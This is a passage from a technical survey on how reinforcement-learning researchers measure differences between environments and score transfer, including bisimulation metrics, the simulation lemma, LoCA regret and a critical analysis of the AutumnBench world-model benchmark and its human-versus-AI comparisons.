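⟨S, A, O, T, Ω, R, C, p(s₀ | c), p(c)⟩

The context c is a number, a list of numbers or a label that identifies one member of the family. It stays fixed during an episode (one run from start to finish). T, Ω and R all take c as an extra input, so c represents both the environment e and the task g in Zhu's notation. The agent may or may not see c. Only the action set has to be the same for every context, so replacing the action "right" with "dash" falls outside the definition.

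The experimenter trains the agent on one set of contexts and tests it on another. Suppose the context c consists of the probability that a move fails and the width of the room, and that training covers failure probabilities from 0 to 0.2 and widths from 3 to 9. A test at 0.1 and width 5 is *interpolation*, because both values lie inside the training ranges. A test at 0.4 is *extrapolation*. In an intermediate case, the agent has trained in dry rooms of every width but in slippery rooms only of width 3, and is tested in a slippery room of width 5. This test combines familiar values in a new way, which Kirk and colleagues call *combinatorial interpolation*.

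These terms describe where a test lies in parameter space, but a small change in the parameters can be a big change for the agent. Suppose the door closes by itself some number of steps after a press. Three steps are just enough to walk through it from A3, but with two steps no agent can reach the food. A change from three steps to two therefore matters more than a change from 20 to 10.

Some parameters have no measure of distance between their values. Procgen, a set of arcade games, generates each level from a random seed, and level 201 is no closer to level 200 than to level 7. The usual protocol trains an agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range, so the experimenter controls how many levels the agent trains on but not how they differ. The cell that contains the button is a similar case. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025)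 generates training data for contexts near a single training context by treating the dynamics and rewards as linear functions of c. This is reasonable for the slipperiness of a floor, whose effects change gradually, but not for the button's location, because the button is either in a cell or not.

*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which giving the agent direct access to the context did not always help.

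### Where the agent goes and what happens there

One way to compare two environments is to run the same policy π in both and compare the states it visits. The discounted visitation distribution is

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s | π)

and the difference between the two distributions is often measured by their total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₛ |P(s) − Q(s)|

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no state in common.

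For example, suppose an agent always goes up, up, press, down, right, right, and, for simplicity, the six states in which it chooses an action count equally. If the button now works only in A1, the door stays closed and the agent gets no food, but the distance over cells is 0 because the agent still passes through the same cells. If the state includes the position of the door, the distance is 0.5. But if the room is unchanged and the agent switches to the other shortest route, the distance is 1/6. Visitation distance therefore depends on both the environment and the policy.

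Comparing the transition probabilities directly avoids this mixture. Suppose a move up from A1 succeeds with probability 0.9 in the old room and 0.6 in the new one, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.3. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the formula for code length has already introduced as D(P‖Q), is

D(new‖old) = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.45 bits

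The divergence is how many extra bits per attempt a perfect model of the old room would need to encode what happens in the new one. It has a different value in the opposite direction, about 0.33 bits, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. When the button moves, the divergence is infinite because that model gives the new outcome zero probability.

Each of these figures describes one state-action pair. To get a single number for the whole environment, the experimenter has to take either the largest figure or an average, and an average needs weights. For example, moving the button changes what happens in 4 of the room's 90 state-action pairs. The largest total variation distance is then 1, and the unweighted average is 0.04.

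### Distances that take account of consequences

Total variation treats all wrong outcomes alike. An action that leaves the agent one cell from where it expected to be can have the same distance, 1, as an action that traps it for good. The *Wasserstein distance* corrects this by asking how much work it takes to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability between two states costs more if the states are further apart:

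W(P, Q; d) = min Σᵢⱼ λᵢⱼ d(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Here λᵢⱼ is the probability moved from state i to state j, and the minimum is over all ways of turning P into Q.

That leaves the question of how far apart two states are. *Bisimulation* is an exact notion of equivalence, in which two states match if every action gives the same reward and the same probabilities of reaching matching states. This is too strict for practice, because the probabilities have to agree exactly. Ferns and Panangaden (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, therefore develop distances based on it. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extend the idea to a state s in one environment and a state s′ in another:

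d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ W(P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | s′, a); d) }

The definition is circular because d appears on both sides, but a computer can find d by starting with d = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly until the values converge.

A door that sticks gives a small example. Once inside, the agent earns 1 per step forever. Outside it earns nothing, and its only action is to push the door, which lets it in with probability 0.9 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. With γ = 0.9, the distance between the two "inside" states is 0. Between "inside" in the first environment and "outside" in the second it is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 1.56. The distance x between the two "outside" states then satisfies

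x = 0.9 (0.1x + 0.3 × 1.56)

so x ≈ 0.46. The optimal values of the two "outside" states are 8.90 and 8.44, which also differ by 0.46.

The match is exact in this example. In general, Tao and colleagues prove that the optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. They also bound the regret of a policy moved from one environment to the other by a weighted sum of this distance and the policy's regret in its original environment. But the distance can be far too pessimistic because it takes the maximum over all actions, so an action that no sensible agent would choose can make two environments look very different. The distance can also be too optimistic about real agents, because it compares states and not observations. Painting the door green leaves the distance at zero, but an agent that recognises doors by colour would fail.

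### What each measure needs to know

| Measure | What the experimenter needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in state visitation | The states that one policy reaches in both environments | Changed rules in places where the policy never goes |
| Difference in transition probabilities | The probabilities for every state and action in both environments | Whether the changed transitions affect any reward |
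| Bisimulation distance | The same probabilities, the rewards, and a common set of actions | Changes of appearance |

In a simulator, the experimenter can read the rules from the code or return to the same state as often as necessary. Neither is possible in a real kitchen or on the web, where the full state is usually unknown and no two attempts start from exactly the same one. Even with perfect resets, estimating a probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.001 takes 250,000 attempts for a single state and action. Bisimulation distances also take a lot of computation because of the Wasserstein step, according to *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012).

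Some measures need only samples. Visús, García and Fernández (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, describe training a model on transitions from one environment and using its average prediction error on transitions from the other as the measure. This is practical, but the error reflects both the difference between the environments and the model's own faults. Other measures compare how well agents perform after transfer. Visús and colleagues note that this may be the best measure of similarity, but that it is usually available only after an agent has learned the second task. It also cannot explain why transfer failed, because it measures only how well the transfer worked.

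### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* connects a difference in transition probabilities to a loss of reward. Suppose the same policy runs in two environments, such as an old one and a new one, or a real one and a learned model of it. Both have the same states, actions and rewards, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let P and P̂ be their transition probabilities under the policy, V and V̂ the resulting values, and ε the largest total variation distance between P and P̂ at any state.

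1. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′), and likewise for V̂.
2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V̂(s′).
3. Let Δ be the largest gap between V and V̂ at any state. The first term is then at most γΔ.
4. Every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The second term shifts at most ε of probability between states, so it is at most γε/(1 − γ).
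5. Therefore Δ ≤ γΔ + γε/(1 − γ), which rearranges to Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 9.9, and the largest possible value is 100. An error of one in a thousand per step could therefore lower the total reward by nearly a tenth of the maximum. This is because rewards about 100 steps away still matter at this discount, and an event with a 0.001 chance per step has about a 10% chance of happening within 100 steps.

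The true worst case is slightly better than 9.9. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the derivation lets the same probability go astray more than once. When the rewards are equal, their corrected bound is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

or about 9.0 here. An environment can reach it. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for as long as it stays on a platform. In the old environment it never falls, and in the new one it falls off for good with probability 0.001 per step. The value drops from 100 to 91.

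The lemma compares one policy in two environments. An agent that plans in a wrong model may also choose the wrong policy, and Lobel and Parr show that its loss can be up to twice as large. But for a change like moving the button, ε is 1 and the bound is close to the maximum value, so it provides almost no information.

### Why a small average error is not enough

The ε in the lemma is the largest error at any state, but researchers usually report an average over test data. Suppose a model has an error of 0.1 in states that make up 1% of the data and no error elsewhere. Its average error is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If a new policy spends half its time in those states, the average rises to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, 50 times as large, although neither the model nor the environment's rules have changed.

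A change of environment can easily move an agent into states where it has little data. For example, if the food moves to the far side of a door that the agent rarely used, the agent has to spend its time there. The damage from a model's errors therefore depends on both the errors and how far the visited states have shifted, and a measure of only one can be low even when the damage is large.

Collecting more varied data reduces a world model's error under new policies. Ghosh replaces a share σ of expert agents' actions with random ones and uses the simulation lemma to derive a bound on this error. The bound is proportional to 1/√σ, so halving it takes four times as many random actions. In the experiments, the error under adversarial policies fell by up to a factor of about 100 as σ increased.

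### Scoring the outcome

Researchers can also score the agent's performance in the new environment instead of measuring the distance between the two environments. Let J be an agent's average total reward.

- The *generalisation gap* is J in the training environments minus J in the test environments.
- *Regret* is the best achievable J in the new environment minus the agent's J there.
- The *score relative to training from scratch* is the agent's J minus that of an untrained copy given the same amount of experience in the new environment. A positive difference is positive transfer. The difference before either has had any experience there is the *jumpstart*.
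- The *samples needed to recover* are the steps of experience that the agent takes to reach a chosen level, such as 95% of the best achievable J.

These scores can rank agents differently. Suppose the best achievable J in a new environment is 80, and an agent counts as recovered when it reaches 76. Suppose also that an untrained agent starts at 10 and reaches 76 after 10,000 steps.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
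|---|---|---|
| J in the old environment | 90 | 50 |
| J in the new environment at first | 40 | 45 |
| Generalisation gap | 50 | 5 |
| Regret at first | 40 | 35 |
| Jumpstart | 30 | 35 |
| Steps to recover | 2,000 | 20,000 |

B looks better on the first three scores, but A recovers ten times faster. B takes twice as long as the untrained agent, so its earlier learning slows it down. A would be the better choice for a robot that can keep learning, and B for one that has to work immediately and won't learn further.

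The generalisation gap is the least reliable of the four measures on its own. An agent that acts at random can have a gap of zero, and an easier test environment can hide a failure. Kirk and colleagues recommend using the gap only alongside performance in the test environments. Calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable score, and outside simulators researchers usually have to substitute the best score anyone has reached.

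### LoCA and the spread of local news

The number of samples an agent needs to recover is not enough alone to distinguish a good model from fast learning. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) presents an experiment designed to separate the two. In LoCA, short for Local Change Adaptation, the reward changes and the dynamics stay the same, as in Tolman's latent-learning experiments.

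The environment has two exits at opposite ends. The experiment has three phases:

1. Exit 1 pays 4 and exit 2 pays 2. The agent trains everywhere and learns to go to exit 1 from almost any position.
2. Exit 1 now pays only 1. The agent starts close to it, behind a one-way passage, so it can discover the new payment but cannot visit the rest of the environment.
3. The agent starts anywhere again, and the experimenter checks whether it goes to exit 2.

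An agent that plans well with a good model should go to exit 2 immediately, while a model-free agent has to learn new behaviour first. The *LoCA regret* adds up the failures during phase 3:

LoCA regret = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) × n

where fᵢ is the share of runs that reach exit 2 in time at check i, and n is the number of training steps between checks.

In a small grid world, van Seijen and colleagues compared this score with the same learners' regret when learning the second task from scratch. The figures are in thousands of steps.

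| Learner | From scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a model-free method | 68.3 | 39.5 |
| Model with full planning | 7.3 | 0 |
| Model that predicts 1 step ahead, limited planning | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| Model that predicts 2 steps ahead, limited planning | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| Model that predicts 5 steps ahead, limited planning | 34.5 | 34.8 |

The last three rows show that an agent can succeed on one task with a poor model. Predicting further ahead made learning from scratch faster but adaptation much worse. Where the agent will be in five steps depends on what it does in between, so these models had learned the agent's old habits along with the rules.

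On a version of Mountain Car, a simple task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, MuZero had a LoCA regret of 2,240 steps at its best setting, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a model-free method. An ideal model-based agent would have a regret of zero.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that the score is informative only in whether it is zero or above zero. An agent that has not adapted by the end of phase 2 has to learn from new experience in phase 3, which model-free agents can do too. They replaced the score with a yes-or-no test of whether the agent reaches nearly the best possible reward across the whole environment during phase 2.

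PlaNet and DreamerV2, the second version of Dreamer, both failed this test on a simulated arm that had to reach one of two targets. They failed partly because they train on a large store of past experience. With the old experience still in the store, DreamerV2's model kept overestimating the reward at the first target. When Wan and colleagues emptied the store at the start of phase 2, the model learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

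*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a partial remedy. When a new experience arrives, the system deletes the oldest experience from the same neighbourhood, not the oldest overall. This substantially improved adaptation in both PlaNet and DreamerV2. The earlier failures were therefore specific to particular designs from 2019 to 2022 and do not show a general limit of learned models. These experiments changed only the rewards, not the environment's rules.

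### When a new environment is meaningfully different

A better standard than the distance between environments or the fall in reward would combine three conditions: the old shortcut fails, the shared causes remain, and an informed solver can succeed. Either measure can be large in a poor test.

The experimenter can check the first condition by running the old policy, or a memorised list of moves, in the new environment. If either still earns most of the reward, the agent can pass the test without a model. Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes a similar condition, which they call domain dependence.

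The second condition is that most of a good model of the old environment is still true in the new one. An intervention on a single mechanism meets this condition by design. For other changes, the experimenter can check the condition by giving one learner a correct model of the old environment and another learner no model, then testing whether the first needs less experience in the new environment.

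To check the third condition, the experimenter gives a planner the new rules and sees whether it succeeds. The agent being tested also needs a way to find out what changed, through an announcement, something it can see, or time to explore.

| Change to the room | Old shortcut fails | Shared causes remain | Informed solver succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each move fails with probability 0.01 | No, it works 95% of the time | Yes | Yes |
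| Pressing in C3 sends the agent to A1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The button works in A1 instead of A3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in four steps |
| The button stops working | Yes | Yes | No |
| All 90 entries change at random | Almost always | No | Sometimes |

The first two changes are too small to test a model, even though the second has a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, at the entries it alters. The last two are too large, because every agent fails without a working button, and random rules test only how well an agent learns from scratch.

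Moving the button meets all three conditions if the agent has time to explore. The agent can press in a cell and then look at the door from B2. In 18 steps, it can test all six cells on its side of the wall. An agent without a model would first have to learn how to move and where it can see the door from. The same change would be an unfair test if the agent had no warning and only six steps.

None of the three conditions has an accepted threshold, such as how far the old policy's score must fall or how much of the old model must remain correct. Kirk and colleagues doubt that a single measure of progress could cover every kind of generalisation. An experimenter can make the choice less arbitrary by testing a series of changes and reporting the scores of the old policy, an untrained learner and an informed planner at each one. For example, the experimenter could raise the chance that a move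 fails from 0 to 0.5 in small steps.

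## WorldTest and AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues designed WorldTest to find out what an agent learns about an environment when it has no task there. The agent first explores without reward, then takes a test whose details it could not have known in advance. The AutumnBench benchmark applies this protocol to small grid worlds. People have scored far higher on it than AI models, but the researchers calculated the human and model scores differently. Most of its tests keep the environment's original rules, so it tests transfer less directly than its first description suggests.

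### From exploration to test

The protocol starts from a base environment M = ⟨S, A, O, T, Ω⟩, which has no reward. A transformation function τ turns it into a test:

τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

M′ is the *challenge environment*, which can differ from M in its states, actions, observations or dynamics. R is the objective, a rule that turns what the agent sees and does in M′ into a score. H is the number of steps in the test. The experimenter randomly draws the *task parameter* ξ, which fixes details such as the goal the agent has to reach. Each type of test has its own τ.

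A run has six steps:

1. The experimenter tells the agent what type of test to expect, including the available actions, the format of the observations and the kind of scoring.
2. The agent explores M without reward for as long as it likes. It can reset M to its initial state at any time.
3. When the agent chooses to start the test, the experimenter draws ξ and applies τ.
4. The agent uses what it has learned to form a policy for M′.
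5. The agent follows that policy in M′ for H steps.
6. The experimenter calculates the score from the agent's observations and actions in M′.

While it explores, the agent does not know the task parameter, the exact target or any change to the dynamics, and it sees nothing from the challenge environment. In the room with the door, an agent preparing for a planning test would know that it must bring about some arrangement of the room, but not whether that means reaching the food or leaving the door closed. If it knew the goal, it could memorise one route. Because it does not, it has a reason to find out what the button does, although it gets no reward for pressing it.

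Because the experimenter scores only behaviour, a low score does not show whether the agent explored badly, learned the wrong rules or used the right ones poorly. The policy in step 4 can also respond to new observations, so an agent may keep learning during the test.

### A treasure hunt on a small grid

Each AutumnBench environment is a short program in Autumn, a language for describing objects on a grid and the events that change them. Warrier and colleagues give the example of a treasure hunt on a 5 by 5 grid, where (x, y) is the cell in column x and row y, counted from 0 at the top left. The agent moves a grey probe with the arrow keys. Three treasures are at random positions. At least one starts hidden and looks like any other black cell until the agent clicks on it and it turns gold.

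The top row is a bar that works as a distance sensor. Its reading is d² + ε, where d is the distance from the probe to the nearest treasure, hidden or not, and ε is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The bar shows one more blue cell than the reading, up to five, so a short bar means a treasure is close. The agent has to discover this, for example by moving the probe around a visible treasure and watching the bar.

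Suppose the probe starts at (0, 1). One treasure is visible at (2, 2), another is hidden at (1, 4), and the third is too far away to matter. The agent presses "down" three times.

| Position of the probe | d² to the visible treasure | d² to the hidden treasure | Blue cells in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| (0, 3) | 5 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| (0, 4) | 8 | 1 | 1 to 3 |

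The bar gets shorter even though the probe ends up further from the visible treasure, so a hidden one must be nearby. The readings are noisy, so a single one cannot locate it, but the agent can wait several steps in each cell and watch the bar vary. At (0, 4) the readings range from 0 to 2, so d² is 1. At (0, 3) they range from 1 to 3, so d² is 2. Only (1, 4) fits both, and a click there turns it gold.

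After exploring, the agent could face any of three types of test. In *masked-frame prediction*, it steps through a recording of frames and actions from the environment. Towards the end, a mask covers part of the grid. The agent must choose which of six options shows what is behind the mask in the final frame, and it scores 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise. For the treasure hunt, the recording might show the bar shrinking as the probe moves down the left side, followed by a click on (1, 4) while the lower rows are masked. An agent that understands the sensor and the clicks would choose the option with a gold cell at (1, 4).

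In *planning*, the agent has to make part of the grid match a target, and it can no longer reset the environment. If C is the set of cells in the target and g gives their required colours, then

score = 1 if the cells in C have the colours g, and 0 otherwise.

For example, the target might be a top row with exactly one blue cell. The agent can move the probe onto the visible treasure by going down once and right twice. The reading there is −1, 0 or 1, so the bar shows exactly one blue cell a third of the time. An agent that knows about the noise will wait for the single blue cell to appear, while one that expects a fixed reading might decide that the probe is in the wrong place.

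The third type, *change detection*, alters a rule partway through the test and scores how accurately the agent identifies when that happened.

### The 43 environments and their players

AutumnBench has 43 environments with one problem of each type, so there are 129 problems. The grids range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. Seventeen environments have some random events, and the other 26 are deterministic. Fifteen imitate physical processes such as buoyancy or plant growth, 14 are based on board games or puzzles such as Nim, and six resemble Atari games. Some belong to more than one of these groups. In 25 environments, things visibly change even when the agent does nothing. Two have a hidden part that changes by itself, such as a timer.

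The agent sees only the colours of the cells and has to infer everything else. The researchers wanted games new to the players but easy for people to grasp, and they keep some problems private so that developers cannot train on them. However, a player who recognises Nim can apply rules learned elsewhere, so some scores may reflect prior knowledge as well as exploration.

The human players used a website where the grid advanced three to eight times a second, whether or not they acted. Before starting, they completed a tutorial for their type of test. The AI models received a written description of the test and each grid as a table of colour words. They had no time limit and could keep notes.

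### Scores up to early 2026

The researchers recruited 517 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and collected 20 human attempts at each problem. Their 2025 preprint compared people with three AI models: OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, also covers Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.6. Each AI model had one attempt at each problem.

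| Player | All 129 problems | Masked-frame prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aggregate | 90.2% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 25.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% |
| Random actions or guesses | – | 16.7% | 39.9% |

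The best score rose by about 12 percentage points between o3 (2025) and Opus 4.6 (early 2026). Opus 4.6 did better than o3 at masked-frame prediction and planning, but slightly worse at change detection. In 12 environments, every AI model scored zero on all three types of problem. These results don't cover newer models.

These scores are imprecise because each model attempted each of the 129 problems only once. The standard error is about four points for both Opus 4.6 and o3, and the difference between them is roughly twice its own standard error. The order of the weaker models is much less certain. Guessing would get about seven of the 43 masked-frame questions right. Opus 4.6 got 19 right, which is clearly better than guessing, but o3 got only 12, and a guesser would do at least that well about one time in 20.

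Warrier and colleagues also report that AI models that cost more to run tended to score higher in only 25 of the 43 environments. The models also differ in training and design, so this result does not show how one model's scores would change with more computing time.

The researchers compared AutumnBench's ranking of the AI models with rankings from other benchmarks, using public scores from March 2026, to check whether it measures something useful elsewhere. The rank correlation was 0.89 with SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, and 0.26 with AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They interpret the high correlation as consistent with software work requiring models to learn how an environment behaves, and the low one as a sign that competition mathematics needs other abilities.

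Six models are too few to support that contrast. The low correlation with AIME depends largely on Qwen, which came last on AutumnBench but second in mathematics. Without Qwen, the correlation rises to 0.70, the same as for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions on which only five of the models had scores. The correlation of 0.50 with TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, is based on three models. The researchers advise caution because the samples are small.

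### How people and models explored

People used resets and waiting more than the AI models did. Resets and waiting each made up 12.5% of the distinct actions in an average human exploration. For each of the three models in the 2025 preprint, the two combined made up at most about 12%.

People also reset more systematically than the models. Warrier and colleagues compared the actions just before each reset with those just after it by finding the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in both. Suppose a player in the room with the door tries up, up, press, down, right, then resets and tries up, up, wait, down, right. Four of the five actions match, so the score is 0.8. The average score was 0.64 for people, 0.36 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.19 for o3.

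Repeating a sequence with one change is a good experiment because any difference in the outcome probably comes from that change. It would show whether a door opens when someone presses the button or at a set time. The high human average is consistent with this kind of hypothesis testing but doesn't prove that people are doing it, since a person might repeat the same opening moves out of habit.

Another measure, *rule coverage*, is the share of a program's conditional rules that take effect at least once while the agent explores. It averaged 92.5% for people, 82.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 78.4% for o3 and 69.3% for Qwen. Each AI model tended to do better in environments where its coverage was higher, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40.

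Coverage shows which rules the agent had a chance to observe, but not which ones it understood. The treasure hunt has seven conditional rules, one for each arrow key and one for clicking on each treasure. An agent that uses all four keys and clicks on one visible treasure has a coverage of five out of seven, or 71%, even if it never finds a hidden treasure. The sensor works at every step and is not one of the seven rules, so the agent can also reach this coverage without noticing that the bar measures distance. Claude 4 Sonnet's coverage was only ten points below the human average, so rules that it never triggered are unlikely to explain most of the difference in scores.

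The researchers also measured how predictable each player's actions became. If a player's recent actions include K different ones, and their entropy is H bits, the *normalised perplexity* is

(2^H − 1) / (K − 1)

A player who uses four actions equally often scores 1. One who uses a single action 70% of the time and the other three 10% each scores about 0.52. People scored lower than the AI models, especially by the end of exploration, and Warrier and colleagues take these lower scores as a sign of better learning. That is plausible for a player who has worked out which actions matter, but a player who is stuck and keeps pressing the same key would also score low.

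The number of different cells that players clicked on shows more directly how people adapted to each environment. In the board game YS322, people averaged 76 different cells, while the AI models averaged between 7 and 23. In another game, XHGKQ, people averaged one cell and the models between 2 and 11. The paper states that people clicked on more cells than every model in every environment, but its table contradicts this. People seem to have used clicks to explore some environments and largely ignored clicking in others.

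According to Warrier and colleagues, the AI models were also poor at revising the rules they had learned. The models often identified a contradiction between a recording and a learned rule, but relied on the rule anyway. Masked-frame prediction keeps the environment's original rules, so in these cases the learned rule must have been wrong from the start. The finding about poor revision comes from reading the models' written reasoning and is harder to verify than the counts of actions.

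One published set of notes shows how such a mistake can arise. Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the arrow keys in an environment with a moving blue cell, watched the cell move along a row, and concluded that "left" moves it right and the other three keys move it left. In the test recording, the cell moved while the player did nothing. The model's notes contain no sign that it had tried waiting during exploration, which could have revealed that the cell moves without any key press. To explain the movement, the model proposed gravity, then oscillation, then a steady upward drift. It never considered that the movement might be random, although this is one of the 17 environments with random events.

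### Twenty human attempts and one model attempt

Warrier and colleagues calculated the human score of 90.2% by taking the 80th percentile of the 20 human attempts at each problem, then averaging these figures over all the problems. They wanted the score to represent a person who takes the task seriously rather than the average participant, because scores from online participants varied a lot, often due to some people making little effort.

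This method can raise the score a great deal. On a problem with a score of 0 or 1, the 80th percentile is 1 if at least five of the 20 attempts succeed, so a problem that three quarters of people fail can count as fully solved. Suppose everyone had the same chance of solving every problem:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected aggregate score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 41% |
| 35% | 90% |
| 50% | over 99% |

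Real problems differ in difficulty, so the second row does not mean that participants succeeded 35% of the time. An aggregate of 90.2% is compatible with an average anywhere from about 23% to 92%. The true average is probably well inside that range, but the aggregate alone does not show whether the average participant did better than Opus 4.6.

A fairer comparison would use the average of all human attempts, or give each AI model 20 attempts and take the same percentile. With 20 attempts, a model's score would rise on problems it solves only some of the time. The researchers gave each model one attempt because of the cost.

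The tutorial is another difference, though its effect is unclear. In eight of the environments, the researchers also tried a prompt with worked examples from the human tutorial. With this prompt, o3's score rose from 18% to 22%, while Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 26% to 14%. With only 24 problems, either change could easily be due to chance. None of the three models tested scored above 26% on these problems with any prompt.

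The human aggregate still helps check that the problems are fair. It shows that at least a substantial minority of people could solve most of them after exploring, so impossible questions alone don't explain AI models' poor scores.

### An agent that already had the rules

Warrier and colleagues also tested an agent that had the actual program for each environment. It did not need to learn anything, because it could run the program to see what would happen, but it still scored below the human aggregate on all three types of problem.

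For masked-frame prediction, the agent ran the program 10,000 times with the recorded actions. The paper's general formula for using a predictive model in this task keeps only the runs that agree with the visible cells, then chooses the option that occurs most often among them:

ĉ = argmax_c Σᵢ 1[run i ends in option c] × 1[run i matches all visible cells]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

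The treasure hunt shows why this can fail even with perfect rules. Near a treasure, the bar takes one of three equally likely lengths at each step. A simulated run with the treasures in the right places would match ten frames of the bar with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. In 10,000 runs, the agent would probably find no match, while a person could work out the treasure's position by elimination. A better algorithm could use the same model but find the answer more often by discarding bad runs after each frame and copying the good ones. The agent's score on this task is therefore an upper bound only for methods that search no better than it does, although the paper describes it as an upper bound for any method based on predicting the next state.

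For planning, the agent tried sequences of actions in the simulator, starting with the shortest, but its search was limited to a depth and breadth of ten. Moving an object from one corner of a 16 by 16 grid to the opposite corner takes 30 steps, so the search would miss that plan. A grid of that size allows 261 actions at each step: 256 clicks, four arrow keys and waiting. The researchers acknowledge that a learned policy could plausibly do better. In change detection, the agent acted at random, so it noticed only the changes its actions happened to trigger.

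The agent's scores therefore show that an accurate world model is not enough for success on AutumnBench, but they do not show how well a competent planner would do with the same model. They also make an AI's low score weaker evidence of a bad world model, because the AI may have learned the rules and failed to use them.

A correct model is not always necessary either. The researchers tested another agent that chose its actions at random and had no memory. Within 1,000 steps, it reached the planning goal 39.9% of the time on average, more often than any AI model in the table except Opus 4.6. This comparison favors the random agent, because the AI models probably took far fewer steps. But the random agent always succeeded in nine environments and never in 13, so a success in one of those nine is weak evidence that an agent has learned anything. Warrier and colleagues go too far when they write,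 in their summary for general readers, that only an agent with a correct world model can solve the challenges.

Two further experiments would make the scores easier to interpret. In the first, an experimenter could give an AI model the program's rules in writing before the test. If its score rose sharply, the model's main weakness would be learning the rules, and if the score stayed low, it would be using them. In the second, the experimenter could test the model without letting it explore first. The difference from its usual score would measure how much it gained by exploring.

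### How different the test environment is

The definition of τ allows the challenge environment to have new dynamics, but only one of the three types of test, change detection, alters a rule. The other two, planning and masked-frame prediction, make up 86 of the 129 problems and keep the rules that the agent explored. In planning, the model is told in the prompt that it will be in the same environment as before, but it is given a goal, as in Tolman's latent-learning experiments, and can no longer reset. Masked-frame prediction uses recordings from the original environment with some of the cells hidden, and the agent steps through frames and chooses an answer instead of taking the usual actions.

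Success on those 86 problems is evidence that the agent has a model of the environment, but not that parts of the model would remain correct if the environment changed. The evidence about any one environment is also limited, because Richens and colleagues' theorem requires competence at a wide range of long goals, whereas AutumnBench sets one planning goal per environment.

Warrier and colleagues have changed their description of the test. When they first published the paper in October 2025, under the shorter title *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*, they wrote that the scored phase takes place in "a different but related environment", and they kept that wording in the December 2025 revision. They also contrasted AutumnBench with URLB, an earlier benchmark, because a URLB agent explores without reward and then performs a task in the same environment. AutumnBench's planning problems follow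 almost the same pattern.

The abstract of the ICML 2026 version no longer mentions a different environment. Warrier and colleagues now emphasise *environment-level queries*, questions whose answers depend on the whole environment and not only on the observed trajectories. For example, an agent may have a thousand recordings of itself failing to reach the food but may never have pressed the button in the room with the door. The recordings don't show whether the food is out of reach, because that depends on what would happen if the agent pressed the button. An agent can answer such a question only if its model covers actions it didn't take in the recordings.

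This description suits planning better than the old one did, because planning depends on whether some sequence of actions can produce the target. It suits masked-frame prediction less well, because the recording supplies the actions, and a model that predicts each next frame accurately already contains the information needed to choose the right option. The paper's appendix shows how an agent could approach all three types of test with a model that predicts the next state, so next-state prediction remains relevant under the new emphasis. However, the predictions must hold for actions outside the agent's usual routine, and the agent must work out from them what it needs to know.

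## How agents detect a changed environment and how detection is scored

AutumnBench's change-detection test can show what an agent has learned because an agent can notice a broken rule only if it expected the rule to hold. Suppose the button in the room no longer opens the door. An agent that knows what the button does presses it, walks to B2 and finds the door closed when it expected it to be open. An agent that only repeats six memorised moves runs into the same closed door, but it had not predicted that the door would be open.

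Detecting a change is good evidence of a world model only if the agent also reports no change when nothing has changed. An agent with a bad model often predicts wrongly even in an unchanged environment, and an agent that reports a change at every step never misses one. A fair test therefore also includes runs in which the environment stays the same.

### Four signals

The simplest signal that an environment has changed is prediction error, the distance between the predicted observation and the real one. Prediction error measured in pixels has the same weakness for detecting changes as it has for scoring models.

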